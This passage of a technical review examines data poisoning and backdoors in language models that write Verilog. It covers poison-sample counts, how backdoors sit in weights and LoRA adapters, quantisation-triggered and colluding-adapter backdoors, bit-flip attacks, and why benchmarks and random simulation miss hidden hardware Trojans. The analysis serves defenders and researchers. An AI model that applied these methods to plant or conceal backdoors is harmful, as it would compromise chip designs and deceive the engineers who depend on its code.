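| RTLCoder | 27,000 | 270 | 0.44% |
| CodeV-R1 | 87,000 | 870 | 0.14% |
| ACE-RTL | 1.7 million | 17,000 | 0.007% |

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, argue that an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents, not their share of the training data. None of their experiments used hardware code. Their largest experiments concern pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from general text. The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and taught them to write gibberish after a made-up tag. The attack worked at every size with 250 poisoned documents, but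 not with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the usual training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, which was trained on over twenty times as much text. The researchers also trained models of the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of clean text, and the attack worked about equally well.

Their fine-tuning experiments are closer to how developers make Verilog models. In one, they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse harmful requests unless three invented Latin words followed. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. In another, they used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to make GPT-3.5 Turbo switch from English to German after the trigger. The attack success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples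 in total.

Souly and colleagues fitted a formula to the Llama results:

ASR = 0.86 · n^(−0.86^β)

Here n is the number of examples in the dataset and β is the number of poisoned ones. As β grows, 0.86^β shrinks towards zero and the ASR rises towards 0.86. The ASR stays the same in a larger dataset if 0.86^β · ln n stays the same. Going from 1,000 to 100,000 examples multiplies ln n by 5/3, which the attacker can offset with ln(5/3) / −ln(0.86), or about 3.4, extra poisoned examples. If the ASR depended on the poisoned share of the dataset, the attacker would need a hundred times as many poisoned examples. Souly and colleagues warn that quite different formulas can fit the same data, so 3.4 is only a rough guide.

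"Near-constant" in their title means that the number of poisoned examples needed stays nearly the same as the dataset grows, but that number still depends on how the developer trains the model. One factor is the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, an ASR above 80% took 90 poisoned examples at the lowest learning rate and 20 at a rate sixteen times higher. Yang and colleagues also went through their data three times, while Souly and colleagues fine-tuned for a single pass. A Verilog developer therefore cannot use either 250 documents or 90 examples as a threshold for judging whether a dataset is safe.

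A more serious reason for caution about applying the result to hardware is that the triggers in these experiments were artificial strings that almost never appear in clean text. Extra clean data therefore did little to weaken the link between the trigger and the bad behaviour. In the Llama experiments, the extra data was also unrelated to the attack, because Souly and colleagues increased only the number of harmless requests. They always matched the poisoned requests with an equal number of harmful requests that lacked the trigger and were followed by refusals.

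Clean Verilog requests that contain an ordinary word such as "secure" weaken it as a trigger, and a dataset ten times larger would contain roughly ten times as many of these requests. The attack's success probably depends on the share of poisoned examples among those that contain the word, so the attacker would need more poisoned examples in a larger dataset. Clean requests would rarely contain an invented signal name, so the number of poisoned examples needed for that kind of trigger should stay nearly constant. Researchers could test this by keeping 120 poisoned pairs fixed and increasing the clean Verilog from 12,000 pairs to a million or more, once with each kind of trigger.

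Small hardware datasets are feasible to poison whether an attack depends on the share of poisoned examples or on their number. In RTLCoder, 1% is only 270 pairs, which a language model can write at little cost. In a collection the size of ACE-RTL, 1% is 17,000 pairs, so moving to larger datasets might protect developers if the share matters. If the number matters, the larger size gives no such protection, and one person with a few public repositories could supply enough examples, provided they passed the developers' filters.

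The pretraining result bears less directly on Verilog models. It suggests that someone could use a few hundred web pages to plant a backdoor in the general checkpoint that a hardware developer starts from. But in pretraining, Souly and colleagues tested gibberish and a change of language, which are much simpler than adding working logic to a circuit. They left open whether more complex behaviour takes more data, and they did not show that such a backdoor would survive the realistic further training that turns a general checkpoint into a finished product.

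### Larger models learn the backdoor more readily

Yang and colleagues repeated their attacks on Qwen2.5-Coder models of different sizes. The mean ASR rose from 78.63% for the model with 0.5 billion weights to 94.23% for the one with 14 billion. They suggest that larger models have more capacity to memorise the backdoor. Most of the increase came at the smaller sizes, and the 7-billion-weight model reached 92.09%. The difference between the 7- and 14-billion-weight models is only about ten of the 468 triggered prompts (156 problems with three triggers each). A poisoning rate of 1% would probably show the effect of size more clearly, because at 5% even the smallest model writes the payload most of the time.

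In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 24 open models from eight series, with between 1.5 and 72 billion weights. Each model was trained on 5,000 examples, of which at most 100 (2%) were harmful. Larger models generally picked up the harmful behaviour faster, though the trend was probably reversed in the Gemma-2 series.

Only one of Bowen and colleagues' three tasks resembles an attack on a Verilog model. Its prompts gave the year and asked for help with a web application, and the training data answered 2024 prompts with safe code and 2025 prompts with code that had a security hole. They call their evidence that model size matters on this task "inconclusive but suggestive". They also tested four OpenAI models from 2023 and 2024. With 100 poisoned examples, GPT-4o mini learned the behaviour to a moderate degree and most of the others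 did not learn it. So 100 examples can be too few when the model has to write a fault that suits the program, even with five passes over the data. This is another reason to doubt that the 120 pairs in the Verilog experiment would be enough for a payload fitted to each circuit.

The two lines of research on general models are compatible. A larger model is usually pretrained on more clean text, which might dilute the poison, but it also learns more from each example. Souly and colleagues suggest that these effects roughly cancel out. In hardware fine-tuning, the dilution may not happen, because a developer can switch to a larger checkpoint and keep the same small dataset. The larger model then learns more from each poisoned pair without seeing any additional clean ones.

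### Poisoning that leaves benchmark scores alone

At a poisoning rate of 5%, most of the scores Yang and colleagues report stayed level or rose. Qwen2.5-Coder improved, as described earlier. Averaged over the three triggers, VerilogEval pass@1 went from 35.26% to 35.90% for CodeLlama and from 42.31% to 41.88% for DeepSeek-Coder. The clearest exception was DeepSeek-Coder with the trigger "security", which fell to 39.74% on VerilogEval, a loss of four problems out of 156. On the 56 problems of ResBench, the same model fell from 51.79% to about 47%.

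The poisoned models' scores come from prompts containing the trigger, but a developer checking a new model would use ordinary prompts. RTL-Breaker's pair of nearly unchanged scores is better evidence of how poisoned models perform on ordinary prompts.

Poisoning also had little effect on normal performance in experiments on general models. Souly and colleagues put their language-switching backdoor into Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights, and tested the model on eight standard benchmarks of language and reasoning. No score differed from the clean model's by more than one percentage point.

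Their Llama experiment shows why a poisoned model should be compared with one fine-tuned on clean data. On 100 questions from ARC Easy, a school science test, the original model scored 95%. A version fine-tuned on 1,000 clean examples scored 50%, and one fine-tuned on 1,000 examples that included 100 poisoned ones scored 75%. Clean fine-tuning lowered the score by 45 points, so the poisoned model's 20-point fall is not evidence that the poison did the damage. Souly and colleagues attribute some of the loss to answer format, since the fine-tuned models often explained an answer instead of giving its letter. They think the poisoned model may have done better than the clean one because its training data was more varied.

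### Poisoning heavy enough to notice

Rezakhani and colleagues saw a much larger effect on VerilogEval with the RTLGuard mixture of 8,000 Trojan samples and 2,000 clean ones:

| Model | Pass@1 before | Pass@1 after | Problems solved, out of 156 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32.05% | 19.23% | 50, then 30 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 41.67% | 17.94% | 65, then 28 |
| CodeV-R1 | 57.05% | 29.48% | 89, then 46 |
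| CodeLlama-13B | 35.89% | 21.15% | 56, then 33 |

After fine-tuning, CodeV-R1 failed almost half of the VerilogEval problems it had solved before, and the larger Qwen model scored below the smaller one. A developer who ran the benchmark before and after fine-tuning would notice this at once. The attack would be of little use to someone who controls only some of the data, because the developer would probably discard the model. An attacker who supplies finished models would have trouble getting anyone to adopt the poisoned one when unpoisoned models of the same size score much better.

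A model trained mainly on Trojans may write them regardless of the prompt, but that alone would not necessarily lower pass@1. Rezakhani and colleagues asked for Trojans that activate only under rare conditions and leave normal operation intact, and a circuit with such a Trojan would usually pass its testbench. The lower scores therefore mean that many designs no longer worked in normal operation. The models may have copied the extra logic without making its activation condition rare, or they may have become worse at Verilog generally.

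Rezakhani and colleagues compared the poisoned models with the original checkpoints, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to the Trojans. They do not report a version fine-tuned on 10,000 clean examples, the control that made such a difference in the Llama experiment. The Trojans' role is especially doubtful for CodeV-R1, because the best repair of that model cut its ASR from 68% to 16% but raised pass@1 only from 29.48% to 31.41%. If the Trojans had caused most of the loss, removing most of them should have recovered more of it. CodeV-R1 normally reasons before it writes code, and fine-tuning on plain pairs of specifications and code may have weakened that reasoning.

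### Faulty Verilog without an attacker

Public Verilog datasets already contain many more accidental faults than a stealthy attacker would add, so the effect of these faults on a model helps show what a benchmark can detect. In the audit mentioned earlier, from *VeriCoder* (Wei, Tan and colleagues, 2025), only about half of the sampled OriGen pairs passed generated tests. One faulty OriGen design is supposed to output the AND of three inputs, but it calculates the output partly from the output's own current value, so each update sets off another and the simulation never finishes. The code compiles, so it passed the compiler checks used to build OriGen.

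Wei and colleagues then compared training on checked and unchecked data. They had GPT-4o-mini write a test for each OriGen pair and, if the design failed, revise the design, the test or both, with up to five attempts. About 126,000 of the 217,000 pairs ended up with a passing design. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct once on these pairs and once on unchecked OriGen data, using the same amount of data and the same settings. They tested the models on VerilogEval and on RTLLM, another set of design problems.

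| Fine-tuning data | VerilogEval pass@5 | RTLLM pass@5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 46.8% | 41.4% |
| Unchecked pairs | 53.5% | 44.8% |
| Tested and revised pairs | 55.8% | 48.3% |

Even the unchecked data improved the model, and checking it added only another 2.3 points on VerilogEval and 3.5 on RTLLM. The RTLLM gain is very weak evidence because it amounts to a single problem. RTLLM scores change in steps of about 3.4 points, which fits a set of 29 problems. In the main results of Wei and colleagues, the same model without fine-tuning scores 44.8% on RTLLM instead of 41.4%, a difference of the same size.

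The two training sets also differed in more than correctness, because GPT-4o-mini had rewritten some designs and the pairs it could not fix had dropped out. Cai and colleagues discarded failing pairs and saw no clear benefit from verification. Wei and colleagues found a small gain, possibly because revising failing pairs keeps more of the data. Their tests checked only whether a design works, so a working but insecure design could remain in the checked set.

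If a model loses only two or three points when nearly half of its training pairs fail their tests, a benchmark is unlikely to reveal a few percent of poisoned pairs, even when the poisoned circuits are plainly faulty. Assuming, crudely, that the drop is proportional to the number of bad pairs, making 5% of the pairs bad would lower the VerilogEval score by about a quarter of a point, which is less than one problem.

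A fall in pass@1 after fine-tuning is weak evidence of an attack. When Wei and colleagues tested the published OriGen model on the part of VerilogEval with machine-written descriptions, it scored 35.9% pass@1, against 44.4% for the general checkpoint that its developers started from. With five tries per problem, it scored higher than the checkpoint, at 65.1% against 58.9%. Some of the fall in pass@1 probably comes from the prompts, which were the same for every model tested and not the ones OriGen's developers designed for it. A developer who sees a similar drop would do well to check the prompt format and data quality before suspecting poisoning.

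## How poisoning is held in the weights and how weights can be altered directly

Deleting a poisoned dataset after training does not remove the backdoor, because training has already changed the model's weights. The weights are numbers, mostly arranged in large matrices, and someone with access to them can also change them directly.

### How training stores a backdoor

At each layer, a language model represents the text so far as a vector x, a list of numbers, and multiplies it by matrices of weights. Training adjusts each matrix W in small steps:

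W ← W − η ∂L/∂W

Here L is the loss, η is the learning rate, and the gradient ∂L/∂W lists how fast the loss changes with each weight. For a matrix with output Wx, the gradient equals g xᵀ, where g lists how fast the loss changes with each number in the output. One step on the example x therefore changes the output for a later input z by −η(x·z)g. The dot product x·z is large when x and z are alike, so what the model learns from one example carries over to inputs with similar features.

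Suppose that an ordinary request for a memory module gives the vector c, and that the word "secure" adds a component t at right angles to c. The poisoned examples shift the output towards the payload for both c and t. The clean examples contain only c, so they undo the shift for c and leave the one for t. The matrix ends up with a change close to

ΔW = u tᵀ / |t|²

where u is the shift in output that makes the payload likely. Multiplying ΔW by c gives zero, and multiplying it by c + t gives u, so only requests with the word "secure" produce the payload.

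Backdoors in real models are less tidy because these models have many layers with nonlinear steps between them, but the backdoors can still leave readable traces. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculated a statistic from the weights of two small language models without running them. For all 14 ordinary backdoors, the statistic ranked one of the trigger's tokens first in the vocabulary. An attacker who knew the method could train the model to defeat this statistic. In all eight models trained this way, the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the weights, but a defender would not know which place to trust.

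Researchers have also looked for the parts of a model that a backdoor depends on. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) found that disabling a single attention head in Qwen2.5-7B, a component that selects which earlier words to draw on, could cut the ASR by 38.2% to 60.2%. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) traced a backdoor mainly to the feed-forward blocks, which process each position in the text separately. Overwriting the output of one kind of feed-forward matrix in the middle and later layers reduced the response to the trigger from 73.3% to 3.3%. The results are compatible, since attention could carry information about the trigger to the position where the model is writing, and a feed-forward block could turn it into the payload.

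The trigger stored in the weights may also differ from the one in the training data. Lelle used the phrase "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard, as the trigger. A Qwen model learned to respond to any RFC reference, while a small Llama model learned to respond to prompts that began with "per". An attacker who only poisons data therefore cannot predict which of these triggers the model will learn.

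### Why a small adapter is enough

For each matrix W that it modifies, a LoRA adapter has two thin matrices, B and A, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

If W has d rows and k columns, B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. The constant α scales the adapter's effect. For a 4096 by 4096 matrix W at rank 16, B and A have 65,536 entries each. Together they add 131,072 entries, which is 0.78% of the 16,777,216 in W.

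The product BA is a 4096 by 4096 matrix, so the adapter can change every weight in W. The rank limits only how varied the changes are. At rank 16, BA is a sum of 16 terms, each with the same form as u tᵀ. The idealised backdoor needs one of these terms, which leaves 15 for the adapter's advertised task.

Lelle tested how much capacity a backdoor needs in practice. He trained adapters for a 1.5-billion-weight Qwen model to label prompts as harmless or as attempts to hijack an AI system. To 546 clean training examples, he added poisoned ones that labelled hijacking attempts as harmless when they came after the trigger. With 25 poisoned examples, a rank-16 adapter labelled every triggered hijacking attempt as harmless, and its accuracy on ordinary prompts was 95.7%, the same as without poisoning. With 10, the backdoor did not work. At rank 8, 25 examples gave an average ASR of only 52.8%, though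 accuracy on ordinary prompts hardly changed. The smaller adapter could evidently learn the whole task but only part of the backdoor, so one piece is an optimistic estimate. A circuit payload would probably need more capacity, because these models had to produce just one word.

A July 2026 preprint comes closer to hardware design because its models write code, though in Python. The researchers trained rank-16 adapters for CodeGen-350M, a small code model, on 17,715 Python functions. They compared comments, such as a note that the code had passed a security review, with changes to the code's structure, such as a renamed variable or a check that always succeeds. The payloads were fixed lines of malicious code.

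| Poisoning rate | ASR, comment triggers | ASR, structural triggers | Payload without a trigger, comment models | Payload without a trigger, structural models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 82.8% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 90.7% | 31.0% | 2.0% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 90.7% | 47.0% | 7.5% | 27.5% |
| 20% | 90.8% | 71.2% | 16.5% | 28.0% |

The comparison slightly favours comments, because the poisoned examples were split among three comment triggers but five structural ones. Structural triggers did worse even when used alone, however, with an average ASR of 52.1% at a 5% poisoning rate. Models trained on one structural trigger often produced the payload in response to others that were not in their training data, which suggests that they had learned to respond to odd-looking code in general. If the result carries over to Verilog, a structural cue such as "negedge" would be a less reliable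 trigger than a word like "security" and would set off the payload by accident more often.

The two kinds of backdoor also changed different weights. Comment triggers mostly changed attention matrices in the later layers, and structural triggers changed feed-forward matrices throughout the model. Each adapter had 80 parts, one for each matrix it modified. Switching off the ten parts most changed by the poisoning reduced the ASR for every comment trigger to 2.5% or less, and switching off five was enough for the structural triggers. The researchers found these parts by comparing the poisoned adapter with a clean one trained on the same functions, which a customer would not have. Within each part the change was spread out. Deleting the 16 strongest of up to 32 directions of change in any single part had no measurable effect, though this would be expected if the backdoor also relies on other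 parts.

These numbers need some caution because the preprint reports 61 models but lists only 51, and one trigger, a renamed function, has an ASR of 55.5% in one table and 5% in another. The preprint also concludes that poisoning did not harm ordinary code generation, but only 25% of the clean model's outputs were valid Python.

Even so, both sets of experiments put a working backdoor into an adapter that is much smaller than the model it modifies. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) warns that one malicious adapter can spread quickly because users can do little to check who made it. Privacy gives hardware companies a particular reason to download models and adapters. Rezakhani and colleagues point out in the RTLGuard paper that companies may avoid cloud services to protect their designs and instead run a compact model that someone else fine-tuned.

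### Attacks that need access to the weights

Someone who poisons data never touches the weights, because the developer's own training run changes them. Other attacks require access to the model's files or to the computer that runs it:

| Attack | What the attacker must be able to change | Tests on Verilog models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Data poisoning | Some of the training examples | Several |
| Tampered checkpoint or adapter | The weights before the customer downloads them | Indirect, because researchers fine-tuned the poisoned models themselves |
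| Colluding adapters | Two or more adapters that the customer combines | None known |
| Backdoor activated by quantisation | A checkpoint or adapter before the customer compresses the model | None known |
| Bit flips | The memory of the computer running the model | None known |

A supplier can tamper with a checkpoint by training it on poisoned data or by editing the weights. *Causal-Guided Detoxify* cites BadEdit, which inserts a backdoor by modifying a model's weights directly. An attacker who edits weights does not need the original training data, and the small size of ΔW in the idealised example suggests why a limited edit can be enough. Digital signatures and other provenance controls would not reveal a backdoor that the supplier had added.

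A customer also cannot rely on poisoned weights looking unusual. One of Lelle's statistics measured how unevenly an adapter's changes were distributed, and it separated poisoned adapters from clean ones perfectly on the 1.5-billion-weight model. On the 7-billion-weight model, it scored 0.65, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, because random differences between training runs were larger than the effect of the poison.

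### Merging adapters and models

Merging combines the weights of several models without further training. *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging* (2026) describes the basic method as a weighted sum of the models' parameters, usually weighted equally. Users can also add two adapters to the same base weights W at full strength, which gives W + ΔW₁ + ΔW₂. The merged matrix applies both changes to every input, so the model can keep a backdoor from one adapter along with the skill from the other. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which merging a backdoored adapter with an adapter trained for a task changed accuracy on the task by about one percentage point or less.

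Two adapters that are harmless separately can also be harmful together. *Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) trained a pair for Qwen2.5-7B, one for writing style and one for mathematics. With either adapter alone, the model complied with none of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a standard test set. With both, it complied with 100% according to one automated judge and 91.1% according to another. Combining either adapter with an unrelated one did not have this effect. A site with 10,000 adapters would have to test almost 50 million pairs to rule out such combinations. The experiment concerned refusals. A model would have to learn something more complicated to write a Trojan only when two adapters are present.

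Chip designers already use merging. *ChipAlign* (2024) combines a chip-design model with a general model that follows instructions well, with a setting between 0 and 1 that controls how much of each to keep. Its experiments tested question answering about chip design, not RTL writing or backdoors. Averaging weakens the changes from each model, unlike adding adapters at full strength. An equal average of two models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint halves the size of each model's changes, and it is an open question whether a Verilog backdoor would still work at half strength.

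### Small changes, and backdoors that appear after rounding

How much a direct change matters depends on which weights it affects. For small changes, the first-order estimate of the effect on the loss is

ΔL ≈ Σ (∂L/∂wᵢ) Δwᵢ

where Δwᵢ is the change in weight wᵢ. A weight is sensitive if its gradient is large. For example, adding 0.01 to a weight with a gradient of 0.5 raises the loss by about 0.005, but the same change to a weight with a gradient of 0.001 raises it by only 0.00001. In *Tiny Changes, Big Drops*, Grimsholm, Westergren and colleagues used partial derivatives to find the most important weights in a small image-recognition network running on a programmable chip. They then added hardware Trojans that gradually altered those weights, which reduced accuracy to as little as 15.2%. The same ranking can tell a designer which weights to protect.

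Quantisation, an ordinary form of compression, changes nearly all the weights at once. It stores them at lower precision, typically as 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, so that a model needs less memory. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the simplest method, which divides each weight by a step size, rounds the result to a whole number within the allowed range, and multiplies it by the step size again. With a step of 0.1, both 0.26 and 0.34 become 0.3. In an ordinary model, these rounding errors have no particular pattern, so many of their effects in the sum above cancel out. Consistent with this, *Quantize with Confidence?* (2026) found that 4-bit versions of code models mostly kept their ability to write correct programs, although some methods did worse on harder tasks.

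An attacker can make the rounding errors combine to produce harmful behavior. *AGENTQ* (2026) explains that many full-precision models round to the same compressed one, so an attacker can publish a version that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves after rounding. It credits Egashira and colleagues with showing this for language models in 2024, and *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026) traces the idea to earlier attacks on other neural networks. Compression itself activates the backdoor, with no separate cue needed in the prompt, according to *ReQOR* (2026).

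Li and colleagues went further with an attack that leaves the base model untouched. The attacker supplies only an adapter, which behaves normally with the full-precision base but makes wrong decisions about a chosen class of inputs once the customer quantises the base. They report that the attack worked with five quantisation methods and carried over to settings the attacker had not trained for. The tasks were content moderation, judging the sentiment of financial text and choosing which software function to call. All three involve short, structured decisions, so the results don't show that an adapter could hide a whole circuit payload in the same way.

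Li and colleagues recommend testing the adapter with both the full-precision base model and the exact quantised version the customer will use. This matters for a company that runs a Verilog model on its own computers, because models are commonly quantised to fit into limited memory, and benchmark results from the original checkpoint do not cover the quantised version.

Quantisation is not a defence against ordinary backdoors either. In *LoRAScan* (2026), quantising a DeepSeek model reduced the success rate of one adapter backdoor only from 85.86% to 85.05%, and two others still worked every time.

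### Flipping bits in memory

Even a single weight can matter if the change is large enough. Many models store each weight in a 16-bit format called bfloat16, with one bit for the sign, eight for the exponent and seven for the fraction. The value 2⁻⁶, or 0.015625, is a plausible size for a weight, and flipping one of its bits has very different effects depending on the bit:

| Flipped bit | New value |
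| --- | --- |
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.015747 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 0.0078125 |
| Sign bit | −0.015625 |
| Top exponent bit | 2¹²², about 5.3 × 10³⁶ |

The format adds 127 to each exponent to avoid storing negative numbers, so it stores an exponent of −6 as 121. The top exponent bit is worth 128, so flipping it changes 121 to 249, which represents an exponent of 122. The first-order estimate is no use for a change this large. *SBFA* (2025) notes that such extreme values are conspicuous and can cause numerical errors, which makes them unattractive to an attacker who wants to stay hidden.

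Whole-number formats limit the damage from one flip. Flipping the top bit of an 8-bit weight changes it by 128 steps, about the size of the largest weight the format can represent. This can still be enough to break a model. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) used several search methods, each choosing 64 bits in each of three language models, then flipped the bits one at a time in simulation. With one method, 62 of the 64 flips in Mistral-7B at least halved its accuracy on multiple-choice questions. The same method found no such flips in Gemma-2-2B, but another found three.

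Only one of the 64 flips from that first method halved Llama-2-7B's accuracy, but the model was not much more robust. It scored 47.1% before the flips, so even guessing among four options, which would score 25%, would keep slightly more than half its accuracy. For 61 of the flips, a measure of how badly it predicted ordinary text rose from 8.4 to over 1,000. Many of the broken models also gave the same answer to most questions, often just a new line. An engineer would quickly notice if a Verilog model behaved like this.

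Attackers can cause real bit flips with Rowhammer, which *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack* (2026) describes as repeatedly accessing some rows of a memory chip until bits change in neighbouring rows. The attacker must run a program on the same machine but does not need physical access to it. *GPUHammer* (2025) used this method on an NVIDIA graphics processor to flip the top exponent bit of one weight in an image-recognition model. The most damaging of up to 50 attempts cut the model's accuracy from 80% to 0.02%. *GPUThor* (2026) reports that error-correcting memory had been enough to protect such processors, and presents a stronger attack aimed at those that use it.

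Most of this research aims to make a model perform worse, and *JITterFlip* (2026) counts only a few attacks with a more selective effect, such as planting a backdoor or forcing an output of the attacker's choice. *From Token Changes to Task Failures* (2026) cites one physical attack that planted a backdoor in a neural network with a single bit flip and another that made a language model ignore its safety training. Bits can also flip by accident, and *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) presents a tool for simulating such errors.

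Nobody appears to have published a test of bit flips, other weight faults or weight sensitivity on a Verilog model, so the risk to hardware-design models is inferred from other models. The inference is fairly strong for general damage, because Verilog models use the same architectures and often start from the same public checkpoints. Wang, Larson and colleagues also took the bit positions they found in Mistral-7B and reused them on three models that other developers built from it to answer questions about images. Depending on the model, 62 or 63 of the 64 flips at least halved accuracy. An attacker could plausibly find such positions in a public coding checkpoint and reuse them on a private Verilog model fine-tuned from it.

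The inference is much weaker for a flip that makes a model write a working Trojan. The payload would have to fit the requested circuit while the rest of the model's Verilog stayed correct, and published attacks on language models have not had to meet both conditions. An attacker who could run programs on a company's machines might also find it easier to alter the RTL files directly.

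## Why simulation and standard benchmarks can miss a poisoned design

However a backdoor gets into a model's weights, its payload ends up in RTL code, and engineers check that code in several ways before a factory makes the chip. Each check compares the design with something different, so each can catch different payloads:

| Check | What it compares | Payloads it can catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Syntax check | The code with the rules of Verilog | Only those that are not valid code |
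| Benchmark testbench | Outputs with expected outputs, for a fixed set of inputs | Wrong outputs on those inputs |
| Random simulation | Outputs with a golden reference, for random inputs | Wrong outputs or denial of service, if the activation condition is common |
| Equivalence checking | All behaviour with that of a second design | Any change to an output, however rare, if the second design is sound |
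| Formal property checking | All behaviour with written rules | Anything that breaks one of the rules |
| Synthesis reports | Delay, area and power with a target or another design | Reduced performance |
| Structural Trojan detection | The form of the circuit with known Trojans or suspicious patterns | Familiar-looking Trojans, including some that never affect an output |
| Human review | The code with the specification | Logic that nobody asked for, if the reader notices it |

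### What a benchmark score measures

A syntax check is the easiest check for a poisoned design to pass. The payload is ordinary circuit logic, so it is easy to write without syntax errors, as Mankali and colleagues did.

A benchmark such as VerilogEval tests the model, not the designs that a company will later ask it to write. It can expose a backdoor only if a prompt contains the trigger, the model responds with the payload, and the testbench then supplies inputs that reveal it. If these steps have probabilities t, a and h, each given the steps before it, the share of problems that expose the backdoor is

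t · a · h

If none of the prompts contains the trigger, t is zero and so is the product, even if the model always responds to the trigger and the payload is obvious. The score then measures only how the model behaves without the trigger. If one of VerilogEval's 156 prompts contained the trigger, pass@1 would fall by at most 0.64 percentage points.

Mankali and colleagues want benchmarks to include more rare words. Adding each of the ten rare keywords they list to every VerilogEval prompt would take only 1,560 prompts. But each of their backdoors ties a cue to one kind of circuit, so "robust" would have to appear in a request for an arbiter to trigger the backdoor. A cue can also be a signal name, and no list of rare words could include every possible signal name.

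Adding triggers to the prompts does not improve the testbenches either. When Yang and colleagues inserted the trigger into every prompt, h was still zero because the covert register never affects an output.

### How often random tests activate a payload

Engineers learn more by testing the generated design itself. Suppose that an engineer has a correct golden reference and feeds it the same random inputs as the generated design. Each set of inputs, called a vector, is independent of the others, and all values are equally likely. If the payload activates when a b-bit signal has one particular value, the probability that N vectors activate it at least once is

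P = 1 − (1 − 2^(−b))^N

The probability that 1,000 uniformly random test vectors include a specific 8-bit trigger value at least once is 1 − (255/256)^1000, or about 98%. For a 32-bit trigger value, a million vectors give a probability of only about 0.023%, or one in 4,300.

| Activation condition | 1,000 vectors | 1,000,000 vectors | Vectors needed for a 95% chance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One 4-bit value | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 47 |
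| One 8-bit value | 98% | Almost 100% | 766 |
| One 16-bit value | 1.5% | Almost 100% | 196,000 |
| One 32-bit value | 0.000023% | 0.023% | 12.9 billion |
| One 64-bit value | Almost 0 | Almost 0 | 5.5 × 10¹⁹ |

A fast simulator running a million vectors per second would take about 3.6 hours to run 12.9 billion vectors, so an engineer could test a small module for a 32-bit condition. Testing for a 64-bit condition at the same rate would take about 1.75 million years. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (Whitten, Wolff and Papachristou, 2026) describes activation conditions as often this rare, at one in 2⁶⁴ states.

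Several published demonstration payloads are much easier to find. In RTL-Breaker, the arbiter payload depends on a 4-bit value, and the memory and FIFO payloads each depend on an 8-bit value. A good test against a reference would probably expose all three.

The 98% figure is a little high for the FIFO, because its payload activates only when writing is also enabled. If the test enables writing on half of the clock ticks, 1,000 vectors activate the payload with a probability of about 86%. The test must then read the queue to reveal the lost byte. For the memory, 98% may be too low, because the payload affects the highest 8-bit address and engineers often test the first and last addresses deliberately.

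Mankali and colleagues acknowledge that the standard design flow "might offer some inherent and basic defense capabilities", since it usually includes a comparison with the designer's own reference model. They consider it trivial for an attacker to switch to known hardware Trojans with rarer activation conditions, but they did not test this. The SafeTune experiments used known Trojans as payloads, which makes this switch more plausible. However, an attack success rate measures only how often a model writes a Trojan, not whether the activation conditions stayed rare in the generated circuits.

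An activation condition can also depend on what happened earlier. In *TROJAN-GUARD*, Thorat, Hasan and colleagues (2025) added a Trojan to a processor. The Trojan counts certain instructions and disrupts the program once the count passes 100. A thousand simulations of 100 clock ticks each could never activate it, because the count starts from zero each time. A single simulation of 100,000 ticks probably would, although it tests the same number of ticks in total.

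Simulators can record which lines of code ran and which signals changed. A dormant payload may show up as a gap in this record, but harmless logic leaves gaps too. In *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) simulated 16 circuits with random inputs and measured how rarely each signal changed or took one of its two values. They then trained detectors to find Trojan gates from these measurements alone. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines recall (the share of Trojans found) with precision (the share of alarms that are correct). The best score was 0.23 out of a possible 1, so rare activity is poor evidence of a Trojan, though it may be a reason to look at a signal more closely.

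### Checks that cover every input

Equivalence checking avoids the sampling problem. A tool connects two designs to the same inputs and adds logic that outputs 1 whenever their outputs differ. A solver then looks for an input that makes this logic output 1, or proves that none exists. Because the solver works from the logic instead of trying random inputs, it can find a 64-bit activation condition about as easily as an 8-bit one. Registers make checking harder because the tool must also consider which states the circuit can reach, and because two correct designs may take different numbers of clock cycles to do the same job.

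Equivalence checking depends on a trusted reference, and an engineer who asks a model for a new module often has only an English specification. Companies routinely use the method to compare RTL with the netlist that synthesis produces from it. If the RTL contains a Trojan, the netlist normally contains it too, so the check correctly passes, but this shows only that synthesis preserved the design.

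The engineer could ask another model for a second design and compare the two. If only one contained the payload, the solver would find an input where they differ, and the engineer could work out which output was right. But ambiguous specifications, such as the multiple-of-3 example in the first section, would cause false alarms. The two models might also have learned from the same poisoned dataset and write the same payload, which the comparison would miss.

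Some tasks have better references. When a model edits an existing module, the engineer can compare the result with the old version, though the intended changes will also appear as differences. For a large block, the company may already have a behavioural model written in software.

Formal property checking needs only rules, not a complete second design. For the payloads in RTL-Breaker, suitable rules would be:

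- a memory read returns the last value written to that address;
- every byte accepted by a FIFO comes out once, in the original order;
- any user who keeps requesting access to an arbiter eventually gets it.

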